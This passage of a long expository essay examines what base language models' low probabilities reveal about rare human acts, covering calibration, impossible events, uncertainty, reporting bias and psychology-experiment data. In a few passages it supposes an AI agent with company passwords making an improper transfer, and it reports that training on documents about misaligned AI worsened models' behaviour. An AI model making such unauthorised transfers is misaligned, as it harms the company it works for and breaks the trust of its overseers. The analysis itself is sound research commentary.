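Ten billion times more text does not exist, but the problem may not be permanent, because the exponent depends on how developers train their models. With the newer families' exponent of −0.13, the factor falls from ten billion to about 50 million, which is still out of reach. Cao and colleagues speculate that the newer models do better because their developers finish pretraining with a stage of higher-quality, less varied text. They could not check this, since the developers of three of the four families have not published the details. The calculation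 assumes that data and parameters grow in proportion, because the experiments varied only model size.

#### Why people rarely see it

Most people never see a chatbot fail in this way, because applications seldom sample from a base model's raw probabilities. One common adjustment is to lower a setting called temperature, which increases the ratios between token probabilities. At a temperature of 0.8, a token that was 10,000 times less probable than the most probable one becomes 100,000 times less probable. Other methods remove low-probability tokens altogether. Cao and colleagues found that lowering the temperature reduced the entropy but raised the log loss on human text, which means the adjusted model covered less of what people write. Instruction tuning had the same two effects, and the largest tuned models had too little entropy.

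These adjustments suppress implausible tokens, but also unusual ones that a person might well have written. They change the probabilities of rare events the most, so a base model's probability for a rare event may differ greatly from the rate at which a deployed version produces it.

A better method exists in theory. Cao and colleagues prove that a model can become entropy calibrated without increasing its log loss, provided that it is possible to predict accurately how unpredictable the text will become after each candidate token. The model would then give less probability to tokens that lead to incoherent text, and could keep tokens that are merely rare. But the procedure needs a separate predictor for every candidate token at every position, and the researchers call it impractical.

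### Improbable, impossible and inconceivable events

A rare continuation can be grammatical and sensible but describe something that could never happen. Two studies from 2025 examined whether base models give less probability to impossible events than to unusual but possible ones, and they at first appear to reach opposite conclusions.

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) wrote 70 sets of phrases for *Shades of Zero*. The phrases in each set begin the same way but end differently, so that the event they describe is probable, improbable, impossible or inconceivable. An impossible event violates the laws of nature, whereas an inconceivable one makes no sense in any world. They asked 149 people to sort the phrases into these categories, with the last labelled "nonsense", and another 50 to rate how likely each event was from 0 to 100.

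| Category | "Chilling a drink using ..." | Judgements that matched the category | Average likelihood rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | ice | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | snow | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | fire | 63% | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | yesterday | 83% | 4.2 |

Hu and colleagues then measured the surprisal of each ending in three GPT-2 models and two Llama 3 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. In all five, average surprisal rose from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable endings, and was highest for ungrammatical endings such as "onto". Most comparisons within individual sets showed the same order.

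Word frequency alone does not explain the models' results. The inconceivable endings used more common words and phrases, which should have lowered their surprisal, and the differences between categories remained after a statistical adjustment for frequency. Hu and colleagues also tested a model that only counts word sequences, using a collection of 2.6 trillion tokens, and it could not separate the four categories. The neural models must therefore have generalised from other text, as they have to for any sentence that nobody has written before.

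They also tested OLMo-7B, an open model, at ten points during its training. It first learned to tell ungrammatical endings from the rest, and only later learned to tell improbable events from impossible ones, which was the last distinction it picked up. Young children also have trouble with this distinction and often say that improbable events are impossible.

These results are good evidence that a base model's small probabilities contain information about what can happen, but they concern the order of the probabilities, not their size. People gave nearly all the impossible and inconceivable events a rating close to zero, while the models' surprisal for those events varied widely. People also rated the improbable events near the middle of the scale, and when they disagreed with the researchers' label, they usually called the event probable. The study is therefore a better test of mildly unusual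 events than of one-in-a-million events.

### When the impossible word fits the topic

Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, designed a harder test. They suspected that models rely on whether a word is related to the topic of the sentence, which usually goes together with whether the event is possible. To separate the two, they compared sentences that differ in one word. One set begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" and has five endings:

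- "doctor" is possible, typical and related to the topic.
- "patient" is possible and related, but not typical.
- "guest" is possible, but neither typical nor related.
- "medication" is impossible but related.
- "stamp" is impossible and unrelated.

A model is correct if it gives the possible sentence a higher probability than the impossible one, so guessing would score 50%. The researchers used 154 English pairs for each comparison and 57 Mandarin pairs. They tested base models from ten families, 35 in all by their own count, although their results list 40. Here are the English scores for two of them:

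| Possible ending vs impossible ending | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| doctor vs stamp | 100% | 100% |
| doctor vs medication | 98% | 94% |
| patient vs stamp | 97% | 97% |
| patient vs medication | 79% | 73% |
| guest vs stamp | 79% | 75% |
| guest vs medication | 31% | 17% |

In the last comparison, all the models scored between 17% and 43% in English and between 22% and 50% in Mandarin. Most of the time, then, they gave a higher probability to an impossible event that fitted the topic than to a possible one that didn't.

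Michaelov and colleagues followed ten Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, through their training. The models improved on the other comparisons but never rose above chance on this one, and the larger ones tended to get worse as training went on. No model in the study had more than 14 billion parameters, so the results do not show whether much larger models do better.

#### How both results can be true

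The two studies used different kinds of impossible event, but this does not explain why their results disagree. The impossible events in *Shades of Zero* mostly break physical laws, while those in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* have an inanimate object doing something that only a living being can do. Other researchers class the second kind as inconceivable, and the models in *Shades of Zero* gave inconceivable events the lowest probability, so the task in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* should, if anything, have been easier.

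Relatedness is a better explanation. Hu and colleagues controlled for word frequency but did not vary relatedness separately. In the examples they print, the improbable endings are related to the topic and the inconceivable ones are not. Snow, for example, is clearly related to cold drinks, but "yesterday" is not. A model could therefore do well by using either possibility or relatedness. In the comparison of "guest" with "medication", the two cues conflict.

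The scores in the table fit a simple account in which possibility and relatedness each add a fixed amount to the log-odds of a correct answer. We can calculate both amounts from the comparisons of patient with stamp, patient with medication and guest with stamp, then use them to predict the score for guest with medication. The predicted scores are 28% for Llama 3.1 8B and 18% for Gemma 2 9B, and the actual scores were 31% and 17%. On this account, possibility affects a model's probabilities, as Hu and colleagues found, but relatedness affects them about twice as much in these sentences.

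Michaelov and colleagues also found that models scored higher when the possible word was common and lower when the impossible word was common. They name word frequency as a possible confound, but the effects of relatedness and typicality remained when they took it into account.

Neither study directly shows how well the models match the frequency of text, because nobody knows how often people write that a guest or a medication discovered a cure. Both frequencies are close to zero. People are very unlikely to write the medication sentence more often than the guest sentence when they mean it literally, but a model's training data also includes metaphors, mistakes and fiction. The hardest comparison does show that the less probable of two rare sentences is not necessarily the less possible one.

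#### What a model represents and what its probability shows

The models may still have learned the difference between possible and impossible events. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for this difference in the network's internal activity. They took pairs of sentences from *Shades of Zero*, such as one about baking a cake in an oven and one about baking it in a freezer, and subtracted the activity at the final full stop of one sentence from that of the other. Averaging these differences over many pairs gave a direction in the space of the network's internal states. They could then compare two new sentences by how far each lay along that direction.

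In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this method classified sentences from other collections as well as or better than sentence probability did. One of these collections supplied the English sentences in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*. When the impossible word in a pair was related to the topic and the possible one was not, the internal directions were reliable, but the sentence probabilities were, in the researchers' words, "systematically misled". Results for smaller models were mixed. Preliminary evidence suggests that the directions also affect what a model writes. When Lepori and colleagues added them to the internal states of two models during generation, the output shifted towards improbable, impossible or nonsensical events.

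A sentence's probability also depends on how common its words are, how closely they relate to the topic, and everything else that helps to predict text. These influences can hide a distinction that the network represents quite clearly. Lepori and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier psychological study in which people judged whether various events were possible. They used Gemma 2 9B to predict the share of people who would answer "possible", once from the sentence's probability alone and once from its position along three internal directions.

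| "Someone is about to ..." | People who answered "possible" | Predicted from sentence probability | Predicted from internal directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 70% | 99% |
| clean a road | 97% | 62% | 94% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 57% | 9% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 59% | 94% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 63% | 67% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 60% | 25% |

These are hand-picked examples, but the internal directions also predicted people's answers better than sentence probability did across the three sets of judgements that Lepori and colleagues examined. Predictions based on sentence probability hardly distinguish staying awake for five hours from staying awake for five years.

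## Unfamiliar contexts, and the difference between a rare act and an uncertain guess

A probability of 0.001 can mean that people do something once in a thousand times, or that a predictor has too little information about what people do in this situation and assigns a one-in-a-thousand chance that they always do it. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric, because it comes from real variation in what happens, and the second epistemic, because it comes from a lack of knowledge.

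### What repetition reveals

Suppose two forecasters both give a 0.1% probability that the next person to enter an office building will take off their shoes. The first has watched the entrance for years and has seen about one visitor in a thousand do this. The second has never seen the building. She thinks there is a 0.1% chance that it has a rule requiring people to take off their shoes, which everyone would follow, and that without such a rule nobody would take them off.

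The next visitor cannot show which forecaster is which, because their predictions are identical. But suppose that ten visitors in a row take off their shoes. The first forecaster's probability for this is 0.001¹⁰, which is a surprisal of 10 × 6.9 = 69 nats. The second forecaster pays 6.9 nats for the first visitor, and then Bayes' rule settles the matter:

P(rule | shoes off) = P(shoes off | rule) × P(rule) / P(shoes off) = 1 × 0.001 / 0.001 = 1

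The other nine visitors cost her nothing, so her total is about 7 nats.

A more realistic forecaster would allow for both possibilities. Suppose she gives the rule a 0.1% chance, but also expects one visitor in a thousand to take off their shoes without it:

| Visitors so far, all with shoes off | Probability of a rule | Probability that the next visitor does it | Surprisal in nats if so |
|---|---|---|---|
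| 0 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 6.2 |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.7 |
| 2 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.001 |

Her total for ten visitors is again 6.9 nats, and it would be the same for a thousand. The 0.1% chance of a rule guarantees that her probability for the whole sequence never falls below 0.001. (Reinforcement learning can exploit this, because a policy that keeps repeating an act pays nearly all of its KL penalty at the start.)

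Calibration does not distinguish the two forecasters either. If the second forecaster visits a thousand unfamiliar buildings and one of them has the rule, her predictions about the first visitor to each are perfectly calibrated.

### Coin flips

Base models do update on repetition in roughly this way. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave base models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, along with their instruction-tuned versions, a series of coin flips to continue. All the models favoured heads at the start. When the prompt stated the coin's bias, the base models mostly ignored it and kept giving heads a probability of about 60% to 80%, while the tuned models did somewhat better. Seeing actual flips had much more effect than being told the bias. Three flips improved the predictions considerably, although even a hundred did not bring them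 fully to the true bias.

In another test, the coin landed heads 75% of the time for 50 flips and then 25% of the time for the next 50. The models' predictions fitted Bayes' rule best when the rule gave each flip slightly less weight after every later flip. With a discount of 10% per flip, for example, a flip from 20 flips ago would have 12% of its original weight. Among the Pythia base models, larger ones were no better at this than smaller ones.

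*BayesBench* (2026) compared models with the Bayesian estimate for a coin of unknown bias, (1 + heads) / (2 + flips), which is 92% after ten heads in a row. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often moved too far towards 0% or 100%. The models saw one flip per conversation turn, so this is weaker evidence about base models. But if a model updates too strongly, it gives a repeated act a higher probability than Bayes' rule implies.

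### Why a good predictor hedges in a new situation

Two accounts could describe what people do when they are given too much change. One is that they always return the extra money. The other is that they return it to a human cashier but keep it if a machine made the mistake. If the training data contains no machines, both accounts predict every example equally well, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative plausibility unchanged. If the second account started out a thousandth as plausible as the first, it is still a thousandth as plausible after a million more examples with human cashiers.

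A careful predictor therefore has to give some probability to many things that people would never do. Cohen and colleagues make this argument about an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable account of human behaviour and halves an account's weight for each extra bit needed to describe it. An account that needs ten extra bits to describe an exception keeps about 1/1,024 of the weight it would have without the exception, which again corresponds to a surprisal of 6.9 nats.

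This kind of hedging lowers expected log loss. Suppose there are a thousand possible actions and nothing to indicate which one people choose. Giving each a probability of 0.001 gives a loss of 6.9 nats, while putting 99% on one and dividing the rest equally gives an average loss of 11.5 nats. The even spread is the better prediction, but everyone in that situation may in fact do the same thing, so the small probabilities are not estimates of how often people take each action.

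A real model's ignorance is not always so visible. Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, asked models to complete lists such as "The following 25 manga were drawn by Haru Tanemura", a fictitious artist. The Pythia base models never declined. Those with fewer than a billion parameters made up about 15% of their answers and otherwise tended to repeat themselves, while larger ones made up more than 30%. Predicting a list of titles is sensible, because one nearly always follows such a heading, but the particular titles are guesses.

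In the same study, instruction tuning generally made models invent more and repeat less on real list questions. Ivgi and colleagues also point out that once a model has fallen back on a pattern, the pattern can make particular tokens very probable. A model that doesn't know the answer can therefore assign high probabilities as well as low ones.

### What a good average loss leaves open

Log loss weights each type of context by how often it appears in the text. A type that never appears has zero weight, so two models with the same loss can give completely different probabilities in that type of context. Their predictions there depend on their design and the details of their training.

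In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) started base models from 96 random pairs of tokens, repeatedly added the most probable next token, and let the model see only the latest two tokens. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the starts ended in a single token that repeated forever. The figure was 5% for GPT-Neo-125M and zero for two models of similar size with different architectures. All four had learned from the same collection of text, so the training text did not determine what the models would do with such fragments. Nobody uses a model this way, however, and a few tokens of ordinary context can change the result.

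Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured disagreement between base models more systematically. They compared models of the same size from separate training runs, including models from the Pythia, DataDecide and Qwen families. Their main measure of disagreement is how much the log loss falls when the models' predictions are pooled by taking their geometric average. If two models both give a token a probability of 50%, pooling changes nothing. If one gives it 90% and the other 10%, the pooled probability is also 50%, but each model's loss averages 1.20 nats over the two outcomes and the pool's is only 0.69, so the disagreement is 0.51 nats.

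Disagreement was higher on chess games, chemical formulas, music notation and computer-checked proofs than on ordinary web text, in some cases several times higher. It fell slowly as models grew. On recent web text, the fitted curves imply that making a model ten times larger reduces disagreement by 24% to 37%.

These models were nevertheless well calibrated on the next token. Correcting calibration lowered the public models' log loss by less than 0.34%. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show that a calibrated model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss only because the model fails to use some of the information in the context.

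The tests by Nakkiran and colleagues leave open whether models are calibrated on unfamiliar questions. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) tested a change of subject, but with tuned models that state their confidence in words. They trained the models to state one confidence before reasoning and another after answering, then tested them on question sets outside that training. Their method had the lowest calibration error of those compared on graduate-level science and trivia, and was competitive on harder factual questions. The calibration of stated confidence can therefore carry over to new subjects to some extent. But science and trivia questions are common on the web, so the test is weak evidence about situations that are missing from pretraining.

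### Repeated text and earlier mistakes

A context can also become unfamiliar as it grows, especially when the model is writing it. Repetition is the best-studied case. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a model with 750 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, without any tuning, and gave it the same sentence several times in a row. A single repetition raised the probability of more than 90% of the sentence's tokens, even when the sentence consisted of random words. Further repetitions raised the probabilities until they levelled off. In the articles, only about 0.02% of sentences repeat the one before.

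Even so, the tendency to copy probably comes from the training data. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) counted words in 5.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and found that the more often a word had already appeared in a passage, the more likely it was to appear again. Copying is useful for names and technical terms, but it can produce a loop in a model's own output. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave Pythia base models the first 50 characters of 16,000 human-written sentences and always took the most probable next token. The text began to repeat itself in 82% of cases, and the model's confidence in the next token of the loop rose with each cycle.

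Random sampling makes repetitive loops less common, but the high probabilities inside a loop are still a poor guide to what people write. By the third identical sentence, the context no longer looks like ordinary prose, and the model may be predicting something more like spam or a faulty web page. That prediction could be right for a page that really does repeat itself, but it is not evidence that a person who began with the original sentence would keep repeating it.

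Mistakes in the context could work similarly. Suppose 90% of the records of some task come from careful workers, who make errors in 1% of steps, and 10% come from careless workers, who make errors in 30% of steps. A good predictor gives a 3.9% probability of an error at the first step. After one error, the record probably comes from a careless worker, and the probability of another error rises to 23%. After two errors, it rises to 30%. If the predictor is a model that is also doing the task, its own first error makes it predict more errors.

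*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models' past errors lead to further errors in long tasks. Removing all but the most recent steps from the context of Gemma 3 12B improved its performance considerably, while telling models to check their own work did not fully solve the problem. According to a summary in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect did not depend on size in Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, but it disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. Models learn to reason this way in post-training, so these results concern tuned models. Imitation of a careless worker is also only one possible explanation for them.

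### Attempts to separate the two kinds of uncertainty

Repetition can also be used to test whether a model is showing a rare act or an uncertain guess. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) put a possible answer in the prompt and then asked the model to continue the same text again. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", a model that does not know the answer should copy the one supplied. After "Vänern is", many continuations are reasonable, so seeing one of them should change the model's prediction less.

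The method worked cleanly in a small model trained on artificial questions, some with a fixed answer and others with a new random answer every time. The model copied the supplied answer, right or wrong, when the question had a fixed answer, and ignored it when the answer was random.

On real text, the researchers treated a smaller model's uncertainty about a token as a lack of knowledge if a larger model was confident about it, and as real variation if the larger model was uncertain too. Given one token of each kind, with borderline cases excluded, the repetition test on the base model LLaMA 7B told them apart about 71% of the time, compared with 56% for the model's original uncertainty and 50% for guessing. With Pythia, the test was barely better than guessing. A simple classifier that read LLaMA 7B's internal activity did much better, at 94% on Wikipedia and 79% to 88% on other kinds of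 text. As with impossible events, the network seems to represent a distinction that is largely missing from its output probabilities. But this method wrongly counts gaps in knowledge that both models share as real variation.

Comparing separately trained models has the same weakness. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues divide the loss that better knowledge could remove into two parts:

average model's loss − lowest possible loss = disagreement + remaining error of the pool

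Only the disagreement can be measured without knowing the truth. If a hundred forecasters who had never seen the office building all gave the shoe rule a 0.1% chance, their agreement would make that guess look like a known frequency. In the experiments, disagreement made up a larger share of the total as models grew, although the size of that share depends on an uncertain estimate of the lowest possible loss. For larger models, disagreement was also a better indicator of missing knowledge than the model's own uncertainty or a classifier on its internal activity.

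Measuring disagreement between models takes a lot of compute, because the models have to be trained separately from the start. If two copies share the first half of their training, the disagreement between them falls by about 63%.

Even with a suitable measure, the two kinds of uncertainty can rise together. In an artificial arithmetic task, *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) added wrong answers to the examples in a model's context, and estimates of both kinds rose. This makes sense because inconsistent examples are evidence both that the process is noisy and that the predictor has not worked out the rule.

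### Is anything still unfamiliar?

Pretraining data now covers so much of what people have written that few contexts may be truly new. Nakkiran and colleagues use a version of this idea to explain their results. It has some support, since larger models disagree with each other less, even on chess and chemistry.

Cohen and colleagues reply that simple new events never run out. The simplest event that has not yet happened does become more complex as data accumulates, but they prove that, in any environment, its complexity grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. For example, it eventually grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of the amount of data. Exceptions tied to such events therefore keep short descriptions, and an ideal imitator has to keep giving them weight. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering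 new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem does not show that the new events matter. Most sentences are new in some way, and base models usually handle them well because familiar patterns are enough to predict what follows. New events matter mainly when nothing in the training data indicates what people would do.

Unfamiliar words are a poor guide to whether a situation is unfamiliar. Asking for a refund is a very familiar situation, even if the product has an invented name. Now suppose an AI agent has managed a company's accounts for 400 steps, has working passwords, and must decide whether to approve a transfer. Every word in its context may be common, and the context as a whole may have low surprisal. But people seldom write down each small decision in a long job along with everything they could see at the time, so there may be hardly any record of what people do at step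 401.

Developers can make such situations more familiar to the model by adding transcripts of AI agents to the training data, but those transcripts show how often earlier models act in a certain way rather than how often people do. Without relevant records of people or AI agents, a probability of 0.001 for an improper transfer is mostly a guess. If the agent does make one, its context then shows someone who makes improper transfers, so a second may be far more probable than the first.

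## Probable text and probable human behaviour

Even a base model that predicts text perfectly can be a poor guide to how people behave, because people write far more about some of the things they do than about others.

### What a probability can show about people

Suppose someone wants to know whether an act is common or rare in a certain situation, and a base model gives it a probability below 1 in 1,000. Bayes' rule says how much this should change their mind:

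new odds that the act is common = old odds × P(low probability | act is common) / P(low probability | act is rare)

In a situation that people describe in detail, such as ordering in a restaurant, the model might give a low probability to only 5% of common acts but to 90% of rare ones. A rare act would then be 18 times as likely as a common one to get a low probability. If an act seemed equally likely to be common or rare beforehand, a low probability would reduce the chance that it is common from 50% to about 5%.

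People seldom describe some situations, such as being alone in a lift. Most of what they do there is never written down, so the model might give a low probability to 60% of the common acts as well as to 90% of the rare ones. The ratio is 2/3, so a low probability reduces the chance that the act is common only from 50% to 40%. It is therefore very weak evidence here, even though the model's number is the same as in the previous case.

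Likewise, a high probability is good evidence that an act is common only if the model seldom gives high probabilities to rare acts. This condition fails for rare acts that people love to write about.

The effect of selective writing has a simple form:

odds of the act in text = odds of the act in life × (rate at which people write about doing it / rate at which they write about not doing it)

Suppose 90% of written accounts of getting too much change end with the money returned, and a base model has learned this frequency exactly. If people who return the money are 20 times as likely to write about it as people who keep it, only 31% of people return it (odds of 9 to 20). The model would give the same 90% if both groups were equally likely to write about it and 90% of people returned the money, so its probability alone doesn't show how common returning it is.

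### The notable and the routine

Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, showed how much the frequency of events in text can differ from their frequency in life, a discrepancy they call reporting bias. In their phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" occurs 2.8 million times, "breathed" 0.7 million times and "hugged" 0.6 million times. "Was late" is 15 times as common as "was on time", and "won the race" is six times as common as "lost the race", although most races have more losers than winners.

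Crashes allow a more exact comparison, because there are official figures for them:

| Vehicle | US crashes in 2006 | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The last column is a rough measure because web pages also discuss crashes in other years and countries, but this affects every row. By this measure, a plane crash gets about 18,000 times as many mentions as a car crash.

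Gordon and Van Durme give two main reasons for the bias. People leave out what their readers already know or can work out, so they don't mention that a man has two legs or that a pencil is yellow. They also write more about what interests or matters to them. Being unusual isn't enough to get something reported. A scratch on someone's left arm may be rarer than a pregnancy, but few people would write about it.

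Reporting bias can make misconduct look more or less common than it is. Suppose that one accountant in 10,000 steals from an employer in a given year, and that people are 5,000 times as likely to write about a theft as about an honest year. The odds that a written account describes a theft are then about 5,000 to 10,000, so about a third of the accounts describe one. A model that predicted those accounts perfectly would overstate the rate of theft by a factor of more than 3,000. Text probably understates the rate of petty misconduct that nobody notices or admits to, such as rounding up an expense claim.

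The bias is much smaller where somebody keeps a record whatever happens, as in a bank's transaction history or the transcript of a psychology experiment. The two reporting rates are then nearly equal, so the odds in the text are close to the real odds.

Routine facts also leave indirect traces in ordinary writing. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "Both my legs hurt" implies that people have two legs, and that "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep every day. A model that generalises well could learn such facts from these sentences, even though few of them state the facts directly.

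### Reporting bias in language models

Early models did not learn much from these traces. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, tested GPT-2 XL along with BERT and RoBERTa, two models that fill in missing words rather than continue a text. They compared the verbs each model expected in sentences such as "The person is ..." with estimates of how often people do these things in a lifetime. All three models were further from these estimates than phrase counts from the web were, with a KL divergence of 3.08 for RoBERTa and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2, compared with 2.94 for the counts. The models did better than the counts on some frequent actions, such as blinking and eating, but worse on breathing and thinking, and they exaggerated the frequency of rare events such as dying even more than the counts did.

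The errors also depended on each model's training data. BERT's most probable verb after "The person is" was "killed". Shwartz and Choi suggest that BERT overestimates how often people die because Wikipedia, part of its training data, has many entries about dead people. RoBERTa, which was trained on web text, overestimated newsworthy events such as being murdered or arrested.

Larger models are better at identifying what is typical. The phrase "green banana" is more common in books than "yellow banana", and *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found more generally that writers are less likely to mention an object's colour if it has only one typical colour. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested models with up to 540 billion parameters by giving them sentences such as "It is known that most bananas have the color" and checking whether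 the most probable colour was the one that people consider typical. On 198 objects with a single typical colour, phrase counts from books gave that colour for 44% of the objects and GPT-2 XL for 40%. After five examples, the largest GPT-3 model scored 82% and the largest PaLM model 81%. As the models in these two families grew, their answers also became closer to human judgements than to the phrase counts.

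This is good evidence that large models can learn facts that people seldom state. But the word "most" in the prompt makes the typical colour the expected answer, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. When a story mentions the colour of a banana without such a prompt, "green" may well be the more likely word. A model can therefore have learned that bananas are usually yellow and still correctly give "green" the higher probability. Improving the model does not remove reporting bias from its probabilities, because the bias is in the text it predicts.

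Colours may also be an easy case. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), which concerns models that combine images and text, argues that a model can learn "black" from shoes and apply it to horses, because the colour looks about the same on both. Other unstated facts, such as timing, don't transfer like this. The moments before a game look nothing like those before an exam, and captions seldom mention timing. Human conduct seems closer to timing than to colour, since what people do before a game is little guide to what they do before an exam.

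Reporting bias may also explain why models are better at recognising impossible events than unlikely ones. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) reports that models distinguish impossible events well but often give unlikely events about the same probability as likely ones. It suggests that this is because people write a great deal about unlikely events and almost nothing about impossible ones. If so, a base model's probabilities are a better guide to what people can do than to how often they do it.

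### Whose behaviour the text describes

Much of a base model's training text does not report what people actually did. Novels describe acts that nobody performed, advice columns describe what people ought to do, and arguments describe what the other side would supposedly do. When the context doesn't settle which kind of text the model is predicting, its probabilities are a mixture over the possible kinds. For example, a character in a story who finds a stranger's diary will nearly always read it, since otherwise there would be little reason to mention it, whereas someone who finds one in real life may hand it in.

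The people in the text are not a representative sample either. Gordon and Van Durme repeat an anecdote in which Cyc, a hand-built database of common knowledge, inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, since its only entries for people from that period were for famous ones.

Authors also differ from the population, and a few write much more than the rest. Suppose 1% of people write half of all posts about a situation, and 40% of that group would act in a certain way, compared with 5% of everyone else. If people describe their own conduct honestly, the act appears in 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5% = 22.5% of the posts, although only 5.4% of people would do it.

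People no longer write all of the text that base models learn from. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that in August 2026 about one in four crawlable web pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. Developers filter web pages and add books and other sources, so the share in any training set may be quite different. But a base model that learns from such pages is partly predicting the output of earlier models. Most of those were presumably chatbots, whose answers vary less than people's.

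The web also contains a lot of text about AI, which can affect what a model does when the context indicates that an AI is acting. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch on varying amounts of such text. Adding artificial documents about misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against what its developers or users want, made the models behave worse. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

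A base model may not do what a person would do if its prompt identifies it as an AI. Suppose the model is acting as an AI agent with access to a company's accounts. The relevant training text may be science fiction, news about chatbots and essays on AI risk. The probability of an improper transfer then depends partly on how people imagine such an AI would behave, and may have little to do with how bookkeepers behave.

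### Base models and the variety of human answers

Some researchers have compared models directly with records of what people did. The best evidence for base models comes from Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. In one experiment, participants see strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and press one key for English words and another for non-words. A model reads the transcript up to each response and assigns probabilities to what the participant does next. Its score is the average surprisal of the real responses.

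Base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families nearly always predicted people better than the versions their developers had trained further. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction tuning, 0.14 for training in reasoning and 0.07 for training with images. These effects were small but consistent across model sizes and families. In the Qwen family, the gap between base and instruction-tuned models grew with each generation, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving.

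Binz and colleagues found that a model's top choice matched the human response less often after tuning, so tuned models are not merely overconfident. The gap was largest in experiments on language and on reasoning. The researchers suggest that people rely on rules of thumb and make systematic errors, which base models learn from text, and that training in reasoning then replaces these errors with correct answers. This would make tuned models less useful for studying human behaviour.

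The experimental records help the models because experimenters write down every response, however dull, which leaves little reporting bias within a session. The records also include the participant's earlier responses, from which a model can learn that person's habits. But information about the participant's age, education or nationality made almost no difference to the predictions. The best model had an average surprisal of 1.557, which in nats means it gave people's actual responses a probability of about 21% (a geometric mean). That is useful for studying people in general, but far too low to predict reliably what a particular person will do.

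#### Choosing a number

Post-training also makes models' choice of numbers less varied, as Gu and colleagues found with two models. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the exact probability that models gave each whole number when asked for a random one. In all 15 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the tuned version was further from an even spread, measured by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to make the spread even. For numbers from 1 to 30, this distance was 0.135 in the base version of Gemma 3 4B and 0.966 in the tuned version. The tuned version put practically all its probability on 17 when the start of its answer was supplied.

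People do not choose digits evenly, however. In earlier psychological studies that Ansari cites, 28.4% of 1,770 people asked to name a number from 0 to 9 said 7. The base models that Gu and colleagues examined gave no digit more than about 14%. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* that GPT-4o chose 7 in 97% of its answers to a similar request. The wording differed between these studies, but the base models, though more even than people, are clearly closer to the human figure than GPT-4o is.

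Some details of the base models' choices look human. They chose the lowest and highest numbers in a range only 30% to 60% as often as the others. Psychologists think people avoid these numbers too, because they don't seem random. After tuning, the models avoided them almost completely. They also avoided round numbers, which the base models had not done and the psychologists' account did not include.

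#### Facts about a population

Base models lose their advantage in a different kind of test. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) uses 169 tasks built from ten large US datasets on subjects such as health, work, spending and drug use. A typical question is whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana. The paper compares the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" with the real proportions in each group. A score of 100 means the model's answers are statistically indistinguishable from the data, and a score of 0 means they are no better than an uninformed guess.

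The best open-weight model scored 22 on tasks with one characteristic, such as age, and 17 on tasks with two to five. When the researchers asked for the percentage directly, the best scores were 41 and 33. On a subset of the harder tasks, giving the national average for every group would have scored 46.

In this test, instruction-tuned models did as well as their base versions or better in every model family. This need not contradict Binz and colleagues, who had models continue one person's record, a task close to what pretraining teaches. Plečko and colleagues used a multiple-choice question about a stranger, which a base model may treat as a quiz with one right answer. Even if a base model has learned a lot about people, the probability it gives the letter A after such a question may not reflect that knowledge.

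### Tuned models and the missing spread

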